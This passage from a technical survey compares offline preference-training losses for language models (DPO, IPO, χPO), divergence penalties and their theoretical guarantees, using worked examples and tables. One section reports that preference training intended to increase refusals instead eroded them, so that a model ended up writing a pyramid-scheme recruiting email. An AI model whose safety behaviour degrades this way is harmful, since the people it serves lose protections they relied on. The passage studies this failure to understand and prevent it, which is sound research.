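This doesn't fully explain the summarisation results in the previous section, where DPO's best β was about ten times IPO's. The exponential loss has a ratio of 1, like IPO, but its best β was about the same as DPO's. The shape of each loss at larger gaps probably matters more than its shape near zero.

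Tang and colleagues also constructed a toy example in which reducing the squared penalty doesn't reduce KL. The reference was a mixture of three bell curves, centred on −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and the policy was the same mixture shifted by c. The data came from three narrower bell curves at random positions. KL and the squared penalty are both zero at c = 0, but the squared penalty has other local minima, some far from c = 0. Gradient descent could settle at one of these and leave the policy far from the reference. Offline training normally starts at the reference, which makes this less likely.

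To study this in language models, the team trained T5 models with 700 million parameters to summarise text, using a public dataset of human comparisons. They tracked the KL divergence and the average of ½Δ² over recorded pairs. With IPO's loss and a large β, the squared penalty stayed small and KL followed it fairly closely. With a small β, the penalty grew quickly and became a poor predictor of KL.

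Where the squared penalty and KL were well correlated, both grew by a factor of about 100, the squared penalty from about 0.03 to 3 and KL from about 0.3 to 30. Tang and colleagues describe KL as varying far more, which is true in absolute terms but not in proportion, and conclude that it is hard to control through the squared penalty.

The difference in size may be more informative. If the recorded summaries had come from the policy, KL would have been about half the squared penalty while the policy stayed near the reference. KL was instead about ten times the penalty, which suggests that the policy had moved much further from the reference on its own summaries than on the recorded ones.

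The other losses gave similar patterns, with slightly larger swings in KL for DPO. In separate runs with 110-million-parameter models, the choice of loss made little difference to KL at small β. At large β, IPO and the truncated square kept KL lower than the other losses did. KL also varied during training at a fixed β. Because β doesn't determine KL, a developer who wants a particular KL has to measure it on the model's own responses.

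### A minimal loss with a large KL

A penalty with a different gradient can still have the right policy as a resting point. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, analyse updates of the form

(r − βℓ − b) · ∇log π

on recorded responses, where b is the average of r − βℓ over the responses to the same prompt. This update follows the gradient of the variance loss behind DRO-P and IPO. It doesn't reproduce the gradient that fresh samples would give, but it leaves the optimal policy π* where it is. At π*, the reward equation makes r − βℓ equal to V*(x) for every response, so every term in the update is zero whatever the behaviour policy.

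Cao and colleagues prove that, among a broad class of updates, the only other way to leave π* unchanged is to apply importance weights to whole responses, which adds noise when the responses are long.

Other policies may also be resting points, as in the earlier case where the data contain correct ratings of A and B but none of C. At β = 1, DRO's loss was zero for every V above about 0.35. The table follows the policy as V rises, using C's true reward of 0:

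| V | π for A, B, C | True reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.348 | 0.424, 0.576, 0.001 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| 0.416 (correct) | 0.396, 0.538, 0.066 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.221, 0.300, 0.479 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 0.134, 0.182, 0.684 | 0.18 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.030, 0.041, 0.930 | 0.04 | 1.90 |

At V = 1.5, both recorded responses have lost probability. A has fallen from 0.6 to 0.134 and B, the good response, from 0.3 to 0.182, while C has risen from 0.1 to 0.684. The policy is worse than the reference it started from, yet DRO's loss is zero. The squared penalty takes the falls in A and B into account, but they exactly match the targets that the loss sets at this value of V.

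Preference losses capture even less. At V = 1.5, the log-ratios are −1.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The gap between them is 1 in every row of the table, so for a comparison that B won, IPO's loss is always 0 and DPO's is always 0.31. The KL divergence does change, because it includes C. At V = 1.5, two-thirds of fresh samples from the policy would be C, each with a log-ratio of 1.92.

Cao and colleagues' guarantee for their update does not apply to this case, because it assumes that the data cover the responses of every policy that training could choose. The data here do not cover a policy that answers C.

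A loss can allow this outcome without producing it. If the model stores a separate score for each response and turns the scores into probabilities, IPO or DPO raises B's score, lowers A's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. Stopping at a gap of 1 gives probabilities of 0.380 for A, 0.516 for B and 0.104 for C, so C's probability barely changes. In such a model, the preferred response always gains probability. But language models compute every score from shared parameters, so an update meant for A and B can also change C's score.

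### Preferred responses that become less likely

Several teams training with DPO noticed that the preferred and rejected responses often both became less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's probability. They describe it as benign if the probability goes to responses about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

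Their simplest experiments used statements that a model had to agree or disagree with in one token. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt with one preferred and one rejected token. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability at any point in training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
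|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | forms of "yes" and "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | forms of "yes" and "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, forms of "sure" |

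Some of the largest falls in the preferred token's probability were harmless, since a model that switches from "Yes" to "yes" still agrees. The falls were harmful when the preferred and dispreferred tokens had similar meanings. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it say "Yes".

The way a language model scores tokens may explain this. It turns the text so far into a hidden vector h and scores each token z by the inner product of h and the token's own vector W_z. To raise the preferred token's score relative to the rejected one's, training moves h in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. This also raises the score of any other token whose vector points that way.

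Suppose for simplicity that each token vector has one entry, which measures negation, with values 2 for Never, 1 for No and −1 for Yes. Subtracting Never's entry from No's gives −1, so training lowers h. If No starts with probability 0.8 and the others with 0.1 each, lowering h by 2 widens the log-probability gap between No and Never by 2, as intended. But No's probability falls to 0.13 and Never's to 0.002, while Yes's rises to 0.87. In a real model, training also changes the token vectors, which pushes No's probability up, so No loses probability only when the effect through h is stronger.

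### Competing explanations

These experiments show that some previously proposed causes are not necessary. An 8-billion-parameter model failed on a single example, although other researchers had blamed limited model capacity or many training examples. More examples can still make the problem worse. Razin and colleagues also found similar falls in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which others had blamed. IPO produced similar falls too, which is consistent with the DPO and IPO losses both depending only on the gap.

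Another proposed explanation was that pushing down the rejected response squeezes probability into responses that are already likely. Razin and colleagues prove that this can't be the whole explanation. With h fixed and one-token responses, the setting where the proposal arose, the upward push on the preferred token outweighs the squeeze, so the token's probability never falls. The model above with separate scores behaves the same way.

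For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the hidden vectors at each token of the preferred response to get S⁺, and do the same for the rejected response to get S⁻. The score is

S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖².

According to the theory, pairs with higher scores should make the preferred response lose more probability. The derivation covers only the immediate effect of an update, treats the hidden vectors as freely trainable, and replaces a set of varying coefficients with 1.

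The score nevertheless predicted changes in the preferred responses' log-probability in a test. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group. In every model, the log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the falls, although earlier work had suggested it would, and neither did the similarity of the two final hidden vectors.

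This result is hard to separate from length, because the rejected response was often longer in high-scoring pairs and the preferred response was often longer in low-scoring pairs. The comparison didn't include length as a separate predictor, so it's unclear how much the score predicts beyond what length does.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each model generated two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test set for refusals. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. When both responses were of the same type, the researchers used a reward model to pick the preferred one.

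After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held out of training. Before training, Llama refused twice to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both recorded responses were refusals. They correspond to A and B in the three-response example, and complying with the request corresponds to C. The loss trained the model to prefer one refusal to the other and did not penalise it for making compliance more likely. The responses came from the model itself just before training, so collecting data from the reference model doesn't prevent the problem when each prompt has only two responses.

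The choice of preferred refusal made little difference, since breaking ties at random gave similar results. Training only on pairs in which both responses complied also reduced refusals, so pairs with two refusals weren't the only cause of the drop.

Razin and colleagues don't claim that this happens in all preference training. DPO has made many models better at following instructions, which suggests that displacement is often benign when many answers are acceptable. It is less likely to be benign in mathematics, where few answers are correct, and several teams have reported that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning tests.

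### Keeping the preferred response likely

One common repair adds a supervised term to the loss, −λ · log π(y_w|x), which rewards the model for keeping the preferred response likely. Razin and colleagues compared this with two changes to the data. In one, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. In the other, they replaced the pairs with human-labelled responses from a variety of models. The numbers are average changes in the preferred response's log-probability:

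| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | large drop |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | larger rise than with supervised term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | no drop |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did, even though the preferred responses still lost a great deal of probability. A fall in the preferred response's probability is therefore a warning sign but not a measure of harm, because the harm depends on where the probability goes. The filter tended to keep pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. On these pairs the loss directly lowers the probability of compliance, so less of the lost probability can go there. This filtering discards most of the dataset, and refusal rates fell again when the researchers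 kept more than 15% of the pairs.

In the three-response example, adding a supervised term with a small weight to IPO's loss determines which row of the table training should reach. Among policies with a gap of 1, B is most likely when C has zero probability, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.424, 0.576 and 0. The term removes unrecorded responses whether they are good or bad. This is harmless here, but if C had been an excellent answer that nobody recorded, the model would have stopped producing it.

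DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO, has a narrower penalty that applies only if the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference. In the example, the penalty discourages every V above 1. It doesn't favour any value between 0.35 and 1 over another, and C can still have a probability of up to 0.48.

### Adding KL on fresh samples

The remaining option is to measure the divergence directly. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) combines a preference loss on recorded pairs with a KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy. Nobody has to rate the new responses, because the penalty is computed only from their probabilities under the policy and the reference. The developer still has to generate text during training, so the method is not strictly offline.

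Adding a KL penalty with a small weight to IPO's loss on A and B changes the policy's probabilities for A, B and C to 0.377, 0.512 and 0.112. The gap between A and B is still 1, and the penalty keeps C close to its reference probability of 0.1. The correct probability for C is lower, at 0.066, but finding it would require a rating of C.

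## Whether KL is the right divergence: χ² penalties and pessimism

A KL penalty on fresh samples covers every response the policy gives, including those not in the dataset, but it can still be too weak. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between the policy and the reference, and the logarithm grows slowly. A response that is a million times more likely under the policy than under the reference has a log-ratio of only 13.8, even though the data may contain no evidence that the response is good.

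Huang and colleagues argue that offline training should directly penalise the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's. Their method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), changes one function in the DPO loss. Other theorists have proved sharp guarantees for KL, but they measure success differently, and most of their guarantees also require cautious reward estimates.

### Covering one policy or every policy

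The coverage coefficient of a policy is the average probability ratio over its own responses:

cov(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

averaged over prompts. It equals 1 for the reference and is larger for any other policy. The theory assumes that the reference produced the data, so a large coefficient means that the policy favours responses that are rare in the data. In the three-response example, where the reference gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the coefficient is 3.3 for a policy that always answers B and 10 for one that always answers C.

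A guarantee for an offline algorithm limits how far its policy can fall short of some comparison policy π′. In the most useful guarantees, the limit depends only on cov(π′), so if the data cover one good policy well, the algorithm does almost as well as that policy, even if the data cover other policies poorly. Researchers call this single-policy concentrability. The reference has a coefficient of 1, so such an algorithm also can't do much worse than the reference.

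Under all-policy concentrability, the limit depends on the largest coefficient of any policy that training could choose. For a language model this coefficient is very large, because some of those policies favour responses that the reference almost never gives. Huang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that DPO and PPO have only this weaker kind of guarantee, at least for a simple class of policies.

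Pessimism accounts for the difference. An algorithm that optimises its reward estimates without adjusting for uncertainty can choose a bad policy because of an overestimate anywhere, so it needs data everywhere. A pessimistic algorithm lowers its estimate of a policy's value where data are thin, so it needs good data only for the policy it is meant to match.

### How reward errors carry over to a new policy

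Let e(y) be the error in the estimated reward of response y, and let ε² be the average of e² over the reference's responses. More data make ε² smaller. The trained policy gives different responses, and its average error is

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] · |e(y)| ≤ √(cov(π) · ε²),

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. In the earlier example of overestimation, the reward model gave C a 2 instead of 0, so ε² is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. For a policy that always answers C, the bound is √(10 × 0.4) = 2, exactly the true error. For the KL-penalised policy at β = 1, the bound is 0.84 and the actual average error is 0.69.

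The χ² divergence is ½ Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1]², which equals ½(cov(π) − 1). Penalising it therefore penalises cov(π), which controls how errors carry over. Comparison data do not determine the absolute level of reward, so Huang and colleagues prove the bound for the difference in reward between a response from the policy and one from the reference.

KL does not control these errors in the same way. Suppose a policy usually answers like the reference, but one time in a hundred it gives a response whose reference probability is 10⁻²⁰. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 0.40, but its coverage coefficient is about 10¹⁶. A reward model could be very accurate on the reference's responses and completely wrong about this rare response.

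The error bound also shows how a divergence penalty can produce pessimism. For any β > 0,

√(cov(π) · ε²) ≤ (β/2) · cov(π) + ε²/(2β).

If we subtract (β/2) · cov(π) from a policy's estimated reward, the result exceeds the policy's true reward by at most ε²/(2β), and this bound is the same for every policy. Maximising the penalised estimate therefore maximises a lower bound on true reward, up to a constant, without requiring a separate uncertainty estimate for each response.

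KL can also allow much larger increases in probability than χ². Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R. Under KL, the best policy can multiply a response's probability by up to exp(R/β). Under χ², it multiplies the probability of a response with reward r by 1 + (r − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. λ can't be below the lowest reward, so this factor is at most 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 22,026 for KL and 11 for χ².

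### From DPO to χPO

Both penalties are f-divergences, which have the form Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some convex function f. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, generalised DPO to many of them, in a method known as f-DPO. With z for the ratio π/π_ref, the best policy satisfies

r(x,y) = β · f′(z) + a constant for the prompt.

Subtracting this equation for the rejected response from the one for the preferred response cancels the constant, as in DPO. For KL, f is z log z and its derivative, log z plus 1, gives the DPO loss. Huang and colleagues point out that the f-DPO paper has no theory of which divergence to prefer.

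Pure χ² doesn't fit the recipe. Its best policy can give a response a probability of exactly zero, and the equation then fails for that response. In the example where C is overrated, this happens to A at β = 0.5. χPO therefore adds the two penalties. The combined function is ½(z − 1)² + z log z, whose derivative is

φ(z) = z + log z.

The χPO loss for a pair is

−log σ(β · [φ(z_w) − φ(z_l)]),

where z_w and z_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. This is the DPO loss with φ in place of the logarithm. The full method also clips the quantity inside σ to the range from −2R to 2R.

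The loss behaves like DPO when z is small, because log z dominates φ, but φ grows almost in proportion to z when z is large. At β = 0.1, a response that starts at its reference probability must become 8.8 times as likely under χPO for its implicit reward to rise by 1, compared with 22,026 times under DPO. The same reward difference therefore moves the χPO policy much less.

The next table applies both penalties to the example in which the reward model gives A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and 2 but only B is good:

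| β | Probability of C, KL | True reward, KL | Probability of C, χ² + KL | True reward, χ² + KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

At any given β, the mixture is the stronger penalty because it contains the whole KL penalty, so it is fairer to compare the two at the best β for each. The true reward is then 0.47 with the mixture and 0.38 with KL, compared with 0.30 for the reference. A small β is still unsafe with the mixture, since the policy at β = 0.1 is worse than the reference.

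### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem about χPO concerns true expected reward. It assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reference produced both responses in every pair, and that the model can represent the best policy under the mixed penalty. It also assumes that the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt differ by at most V. With high probability, the trained policy then falls short of every comparison policy π′ by no more than a constant times

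√(cov(π′) · ε²) + β · cov(π′) + ε²/β.

Here ε² is proportional to V² · exp(4R) · log|Π|/n, where n is the number of comparisons and |Π| is the number of policies in the class.

The proof uses the fact that the trained policy maximises the mixed objective under its own implicit reward. The first term in the bound is the error in estimating the reward of π′. The second is a bias, because the penalty lowers the value of π′ in the objective when π′ differs from the reference. The third is the remaining error from overoptimisation. The estimate of the trained policy's reward could be wrong by √(cov(π) · ε²), but the χ² penalty grows with cov(π) and offsets all but ε²/β of this error. A KL penalty can't offset it, because KL can stay small while cov(π) becomes very large.

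For example, if ε = 0.01 and cov(π′) = 4, the best β is 0.005 and each term is 0.02. Doubling β raises the bias to 0.04 and halves the last term to 0.01. Choosing β this way requires knowing cov(π′). Setting β in proportion to 1/√n still works without it, but the bound then grows with cov(π′) instead of its square root. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best β from data.

Because ε² contains the factor exp(4R), the error grows as exp(2R), which is 7.4 for R = 1 and 22,026 for R = 5. The factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Under this model, raters choose the better response 99.3% of the time when two rewards differ by 5, so the exact difference is hard to estimate from their choices.

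The bound V also matters because χPO, like DPO, can leave the probabilities of unrecorded responses undetermined. Suppose the data compare only A with B, and the implicit rewards of any two responses can differ by at most 2. At β = 1, C's probability is at most 0.18 under χPO and 0.34 under DPO, as in the first row of the table. Clipping the loss on recorded pairs doesn't enforce this limit on C. Huang and colleagues suggest restricting the class to policies that satisfy the limit, but acknowledge that this may be hard in practice. They also analyse a two-stage version, which fits a bounded reward model and then optimises a policy against it with a χ² penalty. Its guarantee doesn't involve V.

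The result does not extend to circular preferences either, where the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover such a policy well, but every algorithm does badly on at least one, however many comparisons it has. An iterative version of χPO can succeed if the data also cover good replies to the policies that might compete with it.

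### A safe answer and an unlucky guess

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between KL and χ² with four possible responses to one prompt. For n = 10, the reference policy gives probability 0.5 to a safe response with reward 0.5, 0.4 to a poor response with reward 0, and 0.05 to each of two rare responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The reward class contains only two candidates, and each assigns reward 1 to a different rare response.

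Ten comparisons contain 20 responses, and the probability that none of them is rare is 12%. The data then fit both candidates equally well, and training may pick the wrong one. At β = 0.2 the resulting policies are:

| | Safe response | Rare, truly good | Rare, wrongly rated as good | Poor response | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| KL | 0.44 | 0.004 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
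| χ² + KL | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The KL policy is worse than the reference and makes both recorded responses less likely, as in the likelihood displacement described earlier. The mixed penalty instead raises the probability of the safe response from 0.50 to 0.70.

This comparison is about avoiding a bad outcome. If the two candidates were equally likely, the KL policy would average 0.49 and the mixture 0.43, because a correct guess gives a high reward. But with a hundred rare responses, only one of them good, the guess would nearly always be wrong.

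A well-chosen KL penalty does nearly as well here as the mixture, with a best true reward in the unlucky case of about 0.34 compared with 0.37. As n grows, setting β = 1/log n under KL gives the safe response a probability of about 1 − 2/√n, which is 98% for n = 10,000.

The formal proof against KL therefore adds a second prompt, where the best response is better by a margin of only order 1/log n. A β large enough to avoid the gamble on the first prompt is too large to exploit this advantage on the second, so the KL policy's shortfall can shrink no faster than 1/log n, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. For a million comparisons, these rates give about 0.07 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

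### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. An epoch is one pass through the data. The table gives win rates, averaged over three training runs, with standard errors:

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
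|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

With the usual DPO settings (β = 0.05 and one epoch), χPO and DPO don't differ significantly. χPO does better when training runs longer or the penalty is weaker. At β = 0.005, DPO's summaries became very poor, while χPO's stayed slightly better than the baseline. The χPO policy also stayed closer to the reference in KL than the DPO policy at the same β.

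Part of this is expected, since χPO applies a stronger penalty at the same β. The two methods' best scores are nearly equal, so the experiment supports the claim that χPO is less sensitive to tuning, but not that it produces better summaries when both are well tuned. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in their table differ by a factor of ten. They call the evaluation preliminary, and it covers one small model and one task. *SquareχPO* (2025) builds on χPO to provide privacy and robustness to bad data.

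### Is a supervised term pessimistic enough?

A common fix for DPO, described in the previous section, adds a supervised term that keeps good responses likely. Three 2024 papers, led by Liu, Cen and Fisch respectively, proposed versions of it as a form of pessimism. Huang and colleagues dispute that it works for language models.

The original idea is to choose the policy that performs best in the worst case across the reward functions compatible with the data. In the four-response example at β = 0.2, this policy gives the safe response 79% of the time, because favouring either rare response would do badly under one of the two candidate reward functions. The policy's true reward is 0.47.

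Solving this problem directly is hard for a language model. The supervised term comes from reversing the order, choosing the reward function first and then the best policy for it. The two orders give the same answer if the reward class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. In the example, the average of the two candidates gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5. That average would be the worst case, and the cautious policy is the best one against it.

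If the class contains only the two original candidates, solving the reversed problem means picking one of them, and the policy relies on that choice. The supervised term doesn't help, because both possible policies make the reference's responses equally likely on average. DPO with the term can therefore end up with the same bad policy as plain DPO, whatever the term's weight.

Neural networks with a fixed architecture don't form a convex class, so the proofs in favour of the supervised term don't strictly apply to language models. But the counterexample uses a class of only two functions, which is an extreme case, and a large network may be able to represent something close to the average of two reward functions. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the term usually fails. In the refusal experiments described earlier, adding the term to DPO prevented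 the drop in refusals.

### Sharp guarantees for KL

Much of the recent theory in favour of KL measures loss on the penalised objective instead of true reward. As shown earlier, a policy's shortfall on that objective is β · KL(π‖π*). If the estimated rewards are wrong by a small error e, the shortfall is approximately

Var(e)/(2β),

with the variance taken over responses from π*. The error typically shrinks as 1/√n, so its square shrinks as 1/n. Halving the penalised shortfall takes about twice as much data, whereas halving a shortfall in true reward usually takes four times as much.

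A small penalised shortfall doesn't ensure a high reward, because the penalty also pulls π* towards π_ref. The learned policy's true reward falls short of that of a comparison policy π′ by at most the penalised shortfall plus β · KL(π′‖π_ref). In the three-response example at β = 1, the KL term is 1.20 for the policy that always answers B. The largest possible shortfall in true reward is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here, even if the penalised shortfall is zero.

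Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, proved the first 1/n guarantee for KL that needs the data to cover only π*. Their algorithm lowers each reward estimate according to its uncertainty, then applies the usual KL formula. They also proved that some dependence on the coverage of π* is unavoidable with KL.

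Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, refined the result for a finite table of S prompts and A responses. Let M be the largest ratio π*/π_ref. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is SAM/(βn) for large β and √(SAM/n) for small β, and no algorithm can do better across all such problems. If SAM/n is 0.01, the shortfall is about 0.01 at β = 1, rises to 0.1 at β = 0.1, and stays there as β decreases further.

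This algorithm scores each response by its average rating minus a deduction that shrinks as one over the square root of its number of ratings. A response with no ratings gets an estimate of 0 and a deduction of 1, so both rare responses in the four-response example would score −1. If we ignore the smaller deductions for the recorded responses, the KL policy at β = 0.2 gives the safe response 94% of the time, compared with 70% under χPO. KL can work well with pessimistic rewards, but this method depends on counting how often each response occurs, and long responses hardly ever repeat. Huang and colleagues argue that nobody can faithfully compute the more general uncertainty measures for large language models.

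Without pessimistic rewards, KL still offers some protection when β is large. The ratio π*/π_ref never exceeds exp(R/β), which limits how poorly data from the reference can cover π*. Ji and colleagues compare their result with one by Wu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the robot experiments. That result holds without pessimism, but for rewards between 0 and 1 its bound includes a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,026 at β = 0.1.

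*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) extends the analysis to decisions with several steps and random outcomes. Liu finds that the standard method, which treats its estimates as correct, can lose a constant fraction of the achievable value when many actions are rarely seen and β is below about H/log n, where H is the effective number of steps. The pessimistic method avoids this failure. The threshold resembles the one in the four-response example, where KL also became dangerous at β of order 1/log n, although Liu measures the penalised objective and uses ratings instead of comparisons.

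The penalised objective is easier to learn with χ² than with KL. Zhao and colleagues show that if f is strongly convex, the 1/n rate requires neither pessimistic rewards nor any coverage condition. The χ² function is strongly convex because its second derivative is 1 everywhere. The second derivative for KL is 1/z, where z is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, so the penalty loses its curvature for the responses whose probability rises by the largest factor. Reversing the KL divergence doesn't remove the need for pessimism in the known proofs. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the fast rate for forward KL, again with pessimistic estimates and good coverage of one policy.

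When preferences can be circular, researchers model alignment as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the preferred response. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) proves a 1/n rate for KL-penalised games without pessimistic estimates. The data must cover every case in which one player follows the equilibrium policy and the other follows any policy, which is much more than covering one good policy. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) extends the approach to m players, with a factor of exp(m/β) in the bound, which is about 400 for three players at β = 0.5.

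| Result | Penalty | Separate pessimistic estimates | What the data must cover | Loss measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | χ² + KL | No | The comparison policy | True reward |
| Zhao and colleagues | KL | Yes | π* | Penalised objective |
| Zhao and colleagues | χ² and other strongly convex penalties | No | No condition | Penalised objective |
| Ji and colleagues | KL | Yes | π* | Penalised objective |
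| Liu | KL | Yes | π* | Penalised objective |
| Zhang and colleagues | KL | No | All one-sided departures from equilibrium | Penalised game |
| Chen and Zhang | KL | No | All one-sided departures from the reference | Penalised game |

These results are consistent with the case for χPO. KL works in theory when β is large, when the reward estimates are already pessimistic, or when the data cover far more than one good policy. χ² has the stronger guarantee when β is small and the reward estimates are ordinary.

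### Several reward models

A developer can approximate pessimistic estimates by fitting several reward models and giving each response its lowest score. The models' scores are likely to differ on unfamiliar responses, and where they do, the lowest score will be cautious. In the four-response example, using the lower score from the two candidates would give both rare responses 0, and the KL policy at β = 0.2 would produce the safe response 92% of the time.

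The developer can then train the policy so that the gaps between its implicit rewards match the gaps between these scores, using the squared loss on reward differences from the section on preference pairs. This is a form of reward-model distillation. Because the targets are finite scores rather than win-or-lose labels, a single unanimous vote no longer pushes the gap towards infinity. But an ensemble reveals an error only if its members disagree. If every model rates response C too highly because they all learned the same misleading pattern from the same data, the lowest score will also be too high.

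### Errors with heavy tails

The guarantees above assume bounded rewards. If a reward model's errors have no upper limit, it matters how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose the probability of an error larger than t under the reference is 1/t³. This is a heavy tail, because it falls more slowly than any exponential.

Kwa and colleagues (2024) established that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed reward error. For example, a policy might answer like the reference 99.9% of the time and otherwise give a response overrated by more than a million, which the reference does with probability 10⁻¹⁸. The policy's estimated reward rises by about 1,000, while its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.034. If the overrated responses are of ordinary quality, true quality doesn't improve. Even larger errors give a better trade-off between estimated reward and KL, so the KL-penalised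 objective has no maximum at any β. The formula for V* gives the same result, since the average of exp(r/β) under the reference is infinite.

A χ² penalty does better here. The policy above has a coverage coefficient of about 10¹², so the penalty far outweighs the gain unless β is tiny. More generally, the bound √(cov(π) · ε²) limits the damage whenever the average squared error is finite, as it is for a tail of 1/t³. For a tail of 1/t² or heavier, the average is infinite, so the bound fails too. Capping the reward model's scores at some R restores the earlier limits on the probability ratio, but the limit for KL is still exp(R/β).

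### Probability and meaning

KL and χ² compare the probabilities of responses without considering what the responses mean. A model that switches from "Yes" to "yes" can incur as large a penalty as one that switches from "No" to "Yes". In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to address this by penalising changes in the model's internal representations. They train an additional network to distinguish the policy's representations of the recorded responses from the reference's, and train the policy to make the two hard to tell apart.

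Adding this penalty to DPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 27.8% to 29.7% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 32.3% to 33.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The gains are small and reported without margins of error. The baselines were DPO and SimPO, not χPO. The penalty uses only representations of recorded responses, so it doesn't directly measure how the model has changed on the responses it now gives.

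## Setting the penalty strength and choosing the reference

Developers have to find the right penalty strength, β, by experiment, because no theorem gives it for a real dataset, whichever divergence they penalise. They also have to choose the reference model. These two choices can affect the result as much as the choice of loss.

### What a value of β means

Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so a published value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

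Preference labels have no scale, so the scale of the implicit reward depends on the loss. When raters always prefer the same response, IPO's target is a fixed implicit reward gap, either 1 or ½ depending on how the loss is written, while DPO puts no upper limit on the gap. This is one reason the best values of β for the two losses differed so much in the summarisation experiments described earlier.

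Response length also matters when setting β, because a value that is mild for long responses can be extreme for short ones. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 1 and β is 0.01, so their log-ratios should differ by 100. If one rises by 50 and the other falls by 50, the probability of each token in a 50-token response changes by a factor of about 2.7 on average. In a 500-token response, the average change is only about 10%.

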